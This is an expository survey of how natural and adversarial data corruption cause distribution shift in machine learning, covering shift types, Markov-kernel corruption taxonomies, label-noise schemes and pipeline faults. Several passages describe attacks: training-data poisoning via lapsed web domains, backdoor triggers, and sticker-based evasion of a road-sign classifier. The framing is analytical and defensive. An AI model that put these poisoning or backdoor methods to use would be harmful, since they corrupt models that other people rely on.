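# Natural and adversarial data corruption as causes of distribution shift in machine learning

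## What does it mean for corrupted data to shift a distribution?

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Data corruption is any process, at any stage of building or using the model, that turns the data its developers wanted into different data. A scratched lens corrupts photographs, a tired annotator corrupts labels, and a spammer corrupts a filter's input by rewording a message until the filter lets it through. Each of these can make the data a model learned from differ from the data it is used on, which researchers call distribution shift. Models tend to make more mistakes after a shift, and the size of the increase depends greatly on whether someone chose the corruption with the model in mind.

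### One distribution for training and use

A car might use a classifier to decide, from a photograph of a road sign, whether the sign requires the driver to stop. The photograph is the input, X, and the correct answer, either "must stop" or "need not stop", is the label, Y. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives a probability to every pairing of a photograph with an answer, so it covers both how common each photograph is and which answer goes with it. The clean distribution is the joint distribution on which the developers want the classifier to do well.

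A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. In the simplest version, a right answer gets 0 and a wrong one gets 1. Developers would like to minimise the average loss over the whole distribution, R(f) = E[L(f(X),Y)], where f is the classifier, L is the loss and E is the average over P(X,Y). With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the probability of a mistake. Developers can't calculate R(f) because they don't have the full distribution, so they minimise the average loss on a finite set of labelled photographs and trust that the result carries over. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that this requires the joint distribution in training to equal the joint distribution in use.

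When the two distributions are equal, statistics gives a strong guarantee about the measured error rate. If the classifier's true error rate is 3.8%, the rate measured on 10,000 fresh photographs from the same distribution will be within about 0.4 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. This guarantee does not hold for photographs from a different distribution, even with a million of them.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

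*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines "dataset shift" as any difference between the training and test joint distributions, and classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution can be written as P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X,Y) = P(X|Y)P(Y), where the bar means "given". Each standard shift changes one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

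Invented numbers for the road-sign classifier illustrate what each shift does. In the training data, half the signs are "must stop", and 90% of the photographs of each kind of sign were taken by day. The classifier gets 1% of "must stop" signs wrong by day and 10% by night. For "need not stop" signs, the rates are 3% by day and 30% by night. The overall error rate is therefore 3.8%.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Suppose the car's owner takes up night deliveries, and 60% of the photographs are now dark. The correct label for each photograph is unchanged, but the error rate rises to 12.8%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the same example of covariate shift, a vision model trained by day and deployed by night. A classifier that had learned the true relation between input and label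 would be no less accurate after the shift if the difficulty of the photographs stayed the same. The harm comes from more inputs falling in regions of the input space that the model learned badly.

Label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift, changes P(Y) but leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Suppose the car moves to a district where only 5% of signs require a stop, but each kind of sign looks the same as before. The error rate rises to 5.5% because the harder kind of sign is now more common. If the proportions were reversed, it would fall to 2.1%, so label shift need not increase the error rate. Label shift also changes how likely each label is for an ambiguous picture. If a "must stop" sign is three times as likely as another sign to produce a particular blurred photograph, the probability that the photograph shows a "must stop" sign is 75% when both kinds are equally common, but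 14% in the new district.

Concept shift changes P(Y|X). For example, the government might rule that the level-crossing sign, previously only a warning, now requires every driver to stop. If the sign appears in 4% of photographs, and the classifier had labeled all of them correctly, those labels would now be wrong. The error rate would rise from 3.8% to 7.8%, even though the photographs are the same as before.

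Papers use these terms more loosely than these definitions do. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(X) to stay fixed in concept shift, at least where the inputs determine the label. Tamang and colleagues allow P(X) to change too, and apply the term mainly to new classes that appear after training.

### A changed world and a faulty record

A distribution can shift without any data being corrupted. When the level-crossing rule changed, the old photographs and labels were still an accurate record of the world before the change. The same holds when a country adopts a new set of signs. New designs appear, old ones vanish, perhaps a symbol takes on a new meaning, and the classifier fails. Hodge and colleagues describe a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign is genuine and the picture may be perfect, but the system was never meant to cover it.

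Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, base their method on separating the process that produces the true values, X and Y, from the process that turns the true X into the recorded X*. Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them are about to leave. It can also fall because a failed database join has filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. After the failed join, many loyal customers show zero activity, so the relation between the label and the *recorded* input changes while the relation between the label and the true input stays the same. To anyone who sees only the records, this data fault looks like concept shift.

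Confusing the two can lead to large errors in estimating a model's performance. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and compared two standard ways of estimating a model's current F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, without fresh labels. Reweighting old examples assumes that the population changed, while optimal transport, which matches new records to old labelled ones, assumes that only the recording changed. When behaviour had changed, reweighting missed the true score by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the join had failed, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. With both changes at once, they were 0.11 and 0.36, and assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error than either method, 0.06.

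It is sometimes unclear whether a shift comes from a change in the world or from a corrupted record of it. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift, including blurred camera images, a software module that uses Celsius where the system uses Fahrenheit, more fog than the designers expected, and biased sampling. The blur and the wrong units are clearly corruption. Whether fog corrupts the input depends on what the developers intended. It does if the clean distribution consists of clear views of signs. But if that distribution was meant to include driving in all weather, the fault lies in a training set that left fog out. This fault is selection bias, meaning that some kinds of example were more likely than others to enter the dataset, and it is also a form of corruption. Calling data corrupt therefore requires saying what the clean data would have been.

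### What makes a corruption adversarial

Corruption is natural if nobody designed it to affect the model, and adversarial if someone designed it to cause a particular failure. Natural corruption includes random noise, human error and systematic bias.

Data corruption is adversarial if someone chooses it to make a model err, and natural otherwise. Suppose mud covers a third of one stop sign, and someone has put two small stickers on another, exactly where trials against the classifier showed that stickers change its answer from "must stop" to "need not stop". The stickers are adversarial and the mud is natural, even though the mud alters far more of the picture. A sticker that a fan puts on a sign to advertise a band is also natural corruption, because the fan acts on purpose but without considering the classifier. Label noise, the general term for wrong labels whatever their cause, can also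 be natural or adversarial. A stop sign labeled "need not stop" is natural label noise if an annotator clicked too fast, and adversarial if a saboteur entered the label to make the model ignore stop signs, even though the two entries are identical in the dataset.

It matters how the change came about. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted in *Adversarial Classification* that existing methods for drifting data let the source of the data change over time, but did not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Their model of spam makes that dependence explicit. The spammer incurs a cost for each alteration to a message and gains something if the filter passes it. Suppose a message scores 2.0 above the filter's threshold, and each innocent word the spammer inserts lowers the score by 0.8 at a cost of 1. Three words are enough to get the message through, so the spammer inserts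 three if a delivered message is worth more than 3, and otherwise leaves it alone. Changing the filter's weights can change which alteration is best for the spammer.

Suppose a sticker fools the road-sign classifier in 1% of the positions where it could go. A sticker placed at random fools the classifier about 1% of the time, but an attacker who can test every position against the model can always find one that works. Natural corruption isn't selected to exploit a model's weak spots, though it may still hit them often if it is systematically biased.

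Security researchers use the term poisoning for deliberate changes to the training data, usually within a set limit and at examples that the attacker picks. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain yellow square on a sign. Evasion alters an input to the finished model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they can change and how much of it. The corruption rate is the share of examples that are corrupt, or the chance that any one of them is. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites a case in which researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset at a rate of 8%, and the model's dose of the blood thinner warfarin changed by 75.06% for half of the patients.

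### Two literatures that slowly met

Research on distribution shift and research on attacks developed largely separately. Dalvi and colleagues wrote for a field concerned with spam, fraud and network intrusion, and treated classification as a game between two players. The statistical research on shift took shape at a 2006 workshop on learning from mismatched data, which led to Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (MIT Press, 2009). Amos Storkey's opening chapter classifies shifts by cause and structure, from simple covariate shift to changes of measurement, but has no separate category for shifts caused by attackers.

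In one chapter of the book, also included in a draft of the volume (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008, *Dataset Shift*), Amir Globerson and three co-authors treat natural and adversarial corruption as one problem. Their examples include camera pixels that die with age and spam vocabulary that changes from month to month. They train a classifier to withstand an opponent who deletes the input features whose loss would hurt its performance most. Spammers are real opponents, while the opponent who kills pixels is imagined so that nobody has to guess which pixels will fail. A worst-case test, in which a model's developers search for the plausible corruption that does the most damage, also uses an imaginary opponent.

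In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed adversaries among the causes of dataset shift. They wrote that a spammer "warps the test set" and can cause any kind of dataset shift. Security researchers did not necessarily adopt this vocabulary. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard drew up a common list of eleven intentional and six unintended failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. The list separates shift from attacks. It classes poisoning and altered queries as intentional failures and "distributional shifts" as unintended ones, along with "common corruption", its heading for tilted, zoomed or noisy images. Common corruptions have since become standard simulated faults, such as blur, noise and fog, for testing image models.

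Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, wrote that shifts can come from data corruption that occurs "naturally or adversarially". They added that corruption can enter at any part of the pipeline and that several types can occur together. They write the shifted distribution as the training distribution plus or minus a disturbance, ε. This notation is neat, but it doesn't show whether ε depends on the model, which Dalvi and colleagues had insisted was important.

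Recent papers on testing classify adversarial inputs as covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations as an example, along with changes in background and sensor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, use corrupted inputs to represent natural shift and adversarial inputs to represent malicious shift, and group both under "distribution shift". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define covariate shift in the usual way and list corrupted, adversarial, natural and temporal varieties.

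Zhang and colleagues' measurements also show that common corruptions and adversarial changes can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Their network for reading handwritten digits scored 98.68% on the original test set, 92.07% when half the images had common corruptions, and 50.06% when half were adversarial. If accuracy on the unaltered half stayed the same, the network read about 85% of the corrupted images correctly and about 1% of the adversarial ones. A model that judged film reviews fell from 87.57% to 74.99% with half the reviews corrupted and to 42.89% with half adversarial, which implies, under the same assumption, that it judged hardly any of the adversarial reviews correctly.

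Evasion attacks mostly fit the definition of covariate shift. A stop sign with two stickers is still a stop sign to any driver, so P(Y|X) stays the same and only P(X) changes. The definition no longer fits when the alteration is heavy enough to change what the sign means. It also doesn't fit poisoning that flips labels, which changes the relation between input and label in the training data. Even where the term "covariate shift" fits, it can suggest the wrong remedy. The textbook correction, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe for estimating a model's error, weights each training example by how much more or less common its input has become. In the night delivery example, each dark photograph would get a weight of six and each daylight photograph a weight of slightly less than half. This correction can't help with stickered signs if the training set contains none, and an attacker who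 finds that the classifier has been retrained can move the stickers.

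## How are corruptions classified by what they change?

The terms covariate, label and concept shift describe a difference between two distributions, but not how it arose. For example, a car's camera may take more dark photographs because the owner works nights, a filter has failed or someone has smeared the lens. In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023) classify the processes that produce such differences by which parts of an example they depend on and which parts they change. They define "corruption" broadly, to include changes to the loss function or the set of candidate models, and don't assume that a corruption does harm. Their taxonomy covers only changes to the data. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

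### Markov kernels

The taxonomy is based on the Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each clean example a probability distribution over the examples that developers may observe in its place. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) had already used kernels to help dataset buyers decide, for example, whether many noisy labels are worth more than a few clean ones.

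When the number of possible values is finite, a kernel is a matrix. Each column stands for a clean value and each row for an observed one. The entries in a column add up to 1, because every clean value has to turn into something. Suppose annotators wrongly record 10% of "must stop" signs as "need not stop", and 2% of the other signs as "must stop". Their kernel is:

| | Truly "must stop" | Truly "need not stop" |
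|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "must stop" | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Recorded as "need not stop" | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Multiplying this matrix by the clean distribution gives the corrupted one. If half the signs are "must stop", the share recorded as "must stop" is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.46. The matrix for a process that makes no errors has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When one corruption follows another, multiplying their matrices gives a single kernel, which no longer shows the separate steps.

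### Types of kernel

A *simple* corruption changes one part of an example, the input or the label, and depends only on that part. Rain that blurs every photograph in the same way is a simple corruption of the input, and the annotators' errors above are a simple corruption of the label. A *1-dependent* corruption changes one part and depends only on the other, such as when annotators guess the label of any dark photograph. A *2-dependent* corruption changes one part and depends on both, such as when annotators overlook stop signs mainly in dark photographs. A *joint* corruption changes both parts and depends on both.

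Iacovissi and colleagues build joint corruptions by pairing a kernel for the input with a kernel for the label. They don't pair two kernels that both change the label, because the kernels might give it different values. Each part has three types of kernel, which makes nine possible pairs. They exclude the two pairs in which both kernels depend on the same single part of the example. The other seven form a hierarchy, from a pair of simple kernels to a pair in which both kernels depend on the whole example.

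The table below places some common corruptions in this scheme.

| Corruption | Depends on | Changes | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute noise | Input | Input | Simple | Rain blurs the photograph |
| Random label noise | Label | Label | Simple | Annotators misclick on 2% of signs of either kind |
| Class-conditional label noise | Label | Label | Simple | Annotators miss "must stop" more often than the reverse |
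| Instance-dependent label noise | Input | Label | 1-dependent | Annotators guess when the photograph is dark |
| Instance- and label-dependent noise | Input and label | Label | 2-dependent | Annotators miss stop signs mainly in the dark |
| Adversarial noise | Input and label | Input | 2-dependent | An attacker fits a sticker to each sign |
| Covariate shift | Varies | Input, sometimes label | From simple to a 2-dependent and 1-dependent pair | The car works at night |
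| Label shift | Varies | Label, sometimes input | From simple to a 1-dependent and 2-dependent pair | The car moves to a district with few stop signs |

The entry for random label noise differs from the one in the paper's own table, which lists this noise as depending on nothing. Flipping a label depends on the original label. A kernel that depended on nothing would assign labels to a stop sign with the same probabilities as to any other sign. In an appendix, Iacovissi and colleagues treat random label noise as a symmetric case of class-conditional noise, which fits better. Instance-dependent noise raises a similar difficulty. Researchers usually define it as flipping a label with a probability that depends on the input, but the resulting label depends on the input alone only if the input determines the true label, as a clear photograph of a sign does.

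Covariate shift and label shift have no single place in the table because they are defined by how the distribution changes, and different corruptions can produce the same change. For example, a kernel could turn each daylight photograph into a dark photograph of the same sign with probability 5/9. This simple corruption of the input would raise the share of dark photographs from 10% to 60%, as the night deliveries did. Other kernels could produce the same distribution while also swapping signs and labels. Label shift usually requires changing both the input and the label, because relabelling stop signs without changing their photographs would produce wrong labels instead of making stop signs rarer.

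A kernel also doesn't specify whether the corruption affects the training data or the deployment data. *General Supervision via Probabilistic Transformations* (Mazuelas and Pérez, 2019) allows for both by mapping the two kinds of data to a third, where they can be compared. For example, if the training labels and the deployment inputs are noisy, it maps both datasets to hypothetical data with noisy inputs and noisy labels.

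### The rearrest example

Iacovissi and colleagues illustrate their method with the example of predicting repeat offending. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the data record only whom the police rearrest. They cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrested black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white people. They therefore treat rearrest as a corrupted version of reoffending.

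Here X is a person's group, black or white, and Y is whether the person reoffends. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a reoffender escapes rearrest with probability 1/10 in the black group and 1/5 in the white group. The police never rearrest anyone who did not reoffend. The chance of a wrong label depends on both the group and the true label, so this is a 2-dependent corruption of the label. Its matrix is:

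| | Black, reoffended | Black, did not | White, reoffended | White, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, not rearrested | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White, rearrested | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| White, not rearrested | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The paper applies this matrix to two imaginary populations. In the equal population, the two groups are the same size and half of each reoffends, so the clean distribution, in the order of the columns, is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Black people who are rearrested make up 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of the population, and black people who are not make up 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.275. The same steps for the white group give 0.2 and 0.3, so the corrupted distribution is (0.225, 0.275, 0.2, 0.3). Anyone who treated rearrest as reoffending would conclude that 45% of black people and 40% of white people reoffend, when the true figure is 50% for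 both.

In the unequal population, 60% of black people and 50% of white people reoffend. The clean distribution is (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25), and the corrupted one is (0.27, 0.23, 0.2, 0.3). Iacovissi and colleagues point out that two different clean distributions produced similar corrupted ones, so assumptions about the kernel alone can lead to wrong conclusions.

These numbers illustrate the point only weakly, because the two populations were already similar. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.05 between the clean distributions and 0.045 between the corrupted ones. The small drop is explained by a coefficient that van Rooyen and Williamson use to measure corruption. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is an upper bound on the fraction of the distance between two distributions that remains after a kernel is applied. For labels in the black group, the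 only group in which the populations differ, the coefficient is 0.9. If the police made arrests by tossing a coin, it would be 0, and the data would show no differences in reoffending.

Someone who knew both escape rates could undo this corruption, for example by dividing 0.225 by 0.9 to recover 0.25. Van Rooyen and Williamson call such a kernel reconstructible. Without the rates, arrest data cannot show whether the groups reoffend equally. The figures (0.225, 0.275, 0.2, 0.3) fit equal reoffending with unequal policing, but they fit just as well a population in which the police catch every reoffender and the groups reoffend at rates of 45% and 40%. Iacovissi and colleagues assume in most of their analysis that the kernel is known, and they say that estimating it from corrupted data is, in general, an open question.

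### What "exhaustive" means

Iacovissi and colleagues call their taxonomy exhaustive because, for any clean distribution and any corrupted one, some Markov kernel turns the first into the second. Their argument uses couplings, which match clean examples with corrupted ones, at random if necessary, so that each side has the right distribution. At least one coupling always exists, and for each clean example, the probabilities of its corrupted partners form its column in the kernel's matrix.

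The simplest coupling ignores the clean example and draws a replacement at random from the corrupted distribution. Exhaustiveness therefore guarantees that some kernel maps the clean distribution to the corrupted one, but that kernel may be very different from the process that corrupted the data.

A coupling also does not guarantee that the kernel splits into one rule for the input and another for the label. Suppose the clean distribution contains a single photograph with a single label. A kernel that chooses the recorded photograph and label together could still produce a dataset in which stop signs carry one label and all other signs carry another. Separate rules could not, because they would make the recorded photograph independent of the recorded label.

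Under selection bias, a Markov kernel can produce the corrupted distribution but misdescribes how it arose. Suppose half of all dark photographs fail to upload, so their share of the data falls from 10% to about 5.3%. The natural description is a set of weights that multiply the share of dark photographs by 0.526 and the share of daylight ones by 1.053. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that such weights cannot act as a Markov kernel unless they all equal 1. A kernel has to turn every clean example into a recorded one, but a failed upload leaves no record. The weight of 1.053 also depends on how common dark photographs were originally, while a kernel treats each example without regard to the others. A kernel that turned 47.4% of dark photographs into daylight ones would give the same distribution, but nobody altered any photographs. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*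 (2025) avoids this problem by giving each record a separate yes-or-no variable for whether it enters the dataset.

The mutually contaminated distributions model doesn't fit for a different reason. It treats each labelled collection as a mixture of clean classes, so a folder marked "must stop" might contain 80% real stop signs and 20% others. The model covers the common case where developers have some confirmed examples of one class and many unlabelled ones. A kernel gives the probability of each recorded label for a given true class, while the mixture gives the share of each true class for a given recorded label. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common the classes are.

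Suppose annotators misfile 20% of signs of each kind. If the two kinds are equally common, the "must stop" folder is 80% correct. If only 5% of the signs in a district require a stop, the folder is only 17% correct, because most of its contents are misfiled signs of the other kind. The mixture model also does not specify the folder sizes. Iacovissi and colleagues show how to restate class-conditional noise as a mixture, but a mixture cannot in general be restated as class-conditional noise.

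### Changing the loss or changing the search

The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any model in the permitted set can achieve on a distribution. For each type of corruption, Iacovissi and colleagues prove that the Bayes risk on the corrupted data with the original loss equals the Bayes risk of an altered problem on the clean data. The altered problem has a different loss under label corruption, and both a different loss and a different set of permitted models under input corruption.

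For label corruption, the altered loss is the average of the original loss over the labels that might be recorded, weighted by their probabilities. If L is the original loss and λ(y*|x,y) is the probability that a person in group x with true label y is recorded with label y*, then the altered loss for a prediction f(x) is the sum of λ(y*|x,y) × L(f(x),y*) over all y*.

In the rearrest example, suppose 60% of each group reoffends, and the model predicts a single answer for each group. On clean data, the best prediction for both groups is "will reoffend". With the altered loss, the learner still chooses from the same set of models, but the penalties for errors are different. For a white reoffender, the loss for predicting "will reoffend" is 0.2, because the police miss one in five, and the loss for predicting "will not" is 0.8. For a white person who doesn't reoffend, the losses are still 1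 and 0. The average loss in the white group is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 for "will reoffend" and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "will not". In the black group, the averages are 0.46 and 0.54. The best model for the arrest data thus predicts that every black person will reoffend and that no white person will, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate.

With input corruption, the loss on a clean photograph becomes an average over the corrupted photographs that might replace it. Suppose a faulty camera returns an identical grey frame for 20% of signs, regardless of the sign, and both kinds of sign are equally common. A classifier must give the same answer for every grey frame, so it will be wrong about half of them, and no classifier can have an error rate below 10%. As a function of the clean photograph, every classifier now gives the same fixed answer a fifth of the time, so none can always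 distinguish the two kinds of sign, and changing the loss cannot fix this. Correcting the loss can compensate for known label noise, but the method does not carry over to input corruption in general.

These equalities assume that the loss is bounded and is minimised by reporting the true probabilities, and that the permitted models include the true relation between input and label. They also concern whole distributions, so they do not cover errors from limited data and imperfect training.

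### What the taxonomy leaves out about attackers

Iacovissi and colleagues class adversarial noise as a 2-dependent corruption of the input, because the change depends on both the input and its label. The classification does not depend on the attacker's aim, so natural corruption can also be 2-dependent. For example, if stop signs tend to stand at junctions where lorries splash them with mud, the mud in a photograph depends on both the scene and the kind of sign.

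The notation also does not show whether a corruption of training data is deliberate. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses kernels of the same form for random label errors, for errors that always swap one class for another, and for a backdoor. The backdoor kernel adds a trigger to the input and sets the label to the attacker's chosen class. An accidental fault could have exactly the same kernel. For example, a depot's camera might stamp a yellow square on every picture while its software labels them all "need not stop".

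This backdoor also ranks low in the hierarchy, since the change to the input depends only on the input, and the new label depends on neither the input nor the original label. Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that more complex corruptions are more detrimental, but they compare how corruptions alter the learning problem and how hard it is to correct the loss, so their ranking can't be used to judge how much damage an attacker can do.

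A more serious omission is the case where an attacker chooses the kernel after seeing the model. In a later paper, van Rooyen and Williamson describe the noise process as "fixed", and the Bayes-risk equalities compare all models under a single kernel. Suppose one classifier recognises stop signs by the word and another by the red border, and an attacker can cover either feature but not both. If the attacker always covers the word, the border classifier recognises every stop sign, so the Bayes risk on stop signs is 0. It is also 0 if the attacker always covers the border, because the word classifier still works. But an attacker who knows which classifier the developers chose can cover the feature it relies on and make it miss every stop sign. Dalvi and colleagues' model of spam has this structure, since the spammer's best alteration depends on the filter. To represent it, the kernel needs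 the classifier as an extra argument, which no type in the taxonomy includes.

An attacker may also choose the corruption after seeing the whole training set. Suppose 400 of 10,000 training photographs show the level-crossing sign. An attacker who flips exactly 201 of their labels ensures that most of them are wrong. A kernel that flips each of the 400 labels independently with probability 201/400 changes the same number on average, but it produces a wrong majority only about half the time. To flip exactly 201, the attacker has to take the other labels into account when deciding whether to flip each one. A Markov kernel from whole datasets to whole datasets can represent this dependence, but the types based on a single input and label no longer describe it.

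### A label-noise scheme with a place for adversaries

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives adversaries their own category in a scheme for label noise, using terms borrowed from Rubin's classification of missing data. Labels are "noisy completely at random" (NCAR) if errors are independent of both the input and the true label. They are "noisy at random" (NAR) if the chance of an error depends on some property of the data, such as the input or the true label, but the errors are otherwise random. They are "noisy not at random" (NNAR) if an adversary may choose the errors, possibly with knowledge of the learning algorithm.

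Frénay and Verleysen, whom Diochnos cites for these terms, use NNAR for noise in which the chance of an error depends on the input as well as the true class, as when annotators err more often on dark photographs. Diochnos calls this kind of noise NAR and reserves NNAR for noise introduced by adversaries, so the meaning of NNAR depends on the paper. Diochnos acknowledges that no version of the scheme is universally accepted.

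Diochnos also distinguishes noise from poisoning by who picks the examples. With noise, chance determines which examples can be tampered with, even if an adversary then decides how to change them, whereas a poisoning attacker has a budget and can also pick the targets. Flipping 201 of the 400 level-crossing labels in a dataset of 10,000 is therefore poisoning. If chance had exposed the same proportion of the dataset to tampering, only about eight level-crossing labels would have been included. This difference affects how much corruption a learner can tolerate.

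The three categories are much coarser than the kernel types. NAR includes simple, 1-dependent and 2-dependent label corruption, and the scheme doesn't cover most input corruption. Classifying noise as NNAR also doesn't prove that anyone corrupted the data on purpose. Diochnos sometimes calls any noise process an "opportunistic adversary" for uniformity, and a theorist may assume worst-case errors from annotators who mean no harm.

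The noise in the rearrest example is NAR. Suppose instead that the police caught every reoffender, but clerks deleted a random tenth of the black group's rearrests and a random fifth of the white group's to skew the predictions. The matrix would be the same, but the noise would be NNAR. If the clerks changed their deletion rates every time the court retrained its model, no single matrix would describe their deletions.

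## Where in the pipeline does corruption enter?

A Markov kernel describes what a corruption does to an example, but not at which stage of the pipeline it happens. A wrong label in the training set can make a classifier worse, while the same label in the test set only makes its measured accuracy wrong. The stage also limits who can notice a fault. When photographs are shrunk for a model, the annotators see only the originals, and the engineers who handle the shrunken copies may never look at the originals.

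### Sampling and collection

The maintainers of many of the largest image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 0.4 million images had vanished. Of the 2.9 million still online, 1.8 million no longer matched the original files, although resizing a picture is enough to break the match. The loss of images is a form of selection bias and can change P(X). Where a site has put a new picture at an old address, the caption describes the wrong picture, which changes P(Y|X).

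An attacker can exploit the same delay between listing and download. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one controls every image the list links to on that domain. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, they bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, which included more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private simulation, replacing 1,000 images out of roughly 400 million changed a model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, so P(Y) stays fixed while P(X|Y), the distribution of pictures that go with each caption, changes, which is the reverse of label shift.

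The maintainer saw only the original image, and the user sees only the replacement. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, lets the user check that the downloaded image matches the original. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the warning have no hashes. Strict checking would also discard 62% of the Conceptual Captions images that are still online, most of them presumably harmless. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

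### Labelling

Anyone with the right knowledge can spot a wrong label by looking at the example, but researchers long treated the labels in standard test sets as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of these sets. They used a model's predicted probabilities to find doubtful labels, then had five crowdworkers review each one, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for doodles. The rate was 5.8% for the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes and is commonly used as a test set.

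This method misses any error that the model does not flag. Experts who checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet labels rejected 16% of them, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 12% after seven trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set. Much of the difference depends on what counts as an error. Over half of the unflagged labels that the experts rejected belonged to photographs showing objects of two classes, so the original label was true but incomplete. Without such photographs, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

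Audits of language benchmarks have also found many errors. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written to test advanced models. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of them as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. The corrections raised the scores of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test items, and 18.2% of the items in one benchmark.

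Wrong labels change P(Y|X), often in a consistent pattern that a model can learn. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels had a clear correction. Switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the large network NASNet from first to 29th and the small network ResNet-18 from last to first. These photographs make up only about 3% of the test set, so correcting them left the overall ranking unchanged.

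A saboteur among the annotators would also change P(Y|X), but could choose which labels to falsify. Asking five people about each picture protects against a lone saboteur just as it does against a careless worker, but it fails if the saboteur controls three of the five accounts or if the annotators share a misconception. Volkov and colleagues corrected one photograph's label from a Saharan viper to an American sidewinder, two snakes that look almost identical to a non-expert.

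### Preprocessing and feature computation

Before a photograph reaches a model, software decodes the compressed file into pixels and shrinks the picture to a fixed size. Software libraries do this slightly differently. Some decode files with a faster approximation, and when shrinking a picture, some average neighbouring pixels while others copy the nearest one. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the effect of training a model with one library and running it with another. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 76.39% on ImageNet when the software matched. A different decoder lowered its accuracy by 0.98 percentage points on average, and a different resizing method lowered it by 0.75. All the mismatches together, including some inside the model itself, reduced accuracy by 3.95 points, leaving ResNet-50 less accurate than a smaller network with matching software. Varying the resizing method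 at random during training removed most of the drop from resizing. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) documents that popular libraries still differ in how they smooth an image before shrinking it.

Changing an image's proportions can do much more harm. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) applied a model trained on hospital ultrasound scans to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The model takes images that are wider than they are tall, but the probe's images are taller than they are wide. Stretching them to fit squashed the fetal head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis, and the average error was 49.5 mm. Keeping the proportions reduced the error to 16.1 mm. Testing on the hospital images could not have revealed the problem, because they already had the right shape and both methods treated them identically.

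Leest and colleagues describe a comparable fault in tabular data, a failed database join. The engineers who run the join can spot the false zeros it produces by recording whether each customer matched any listening events.

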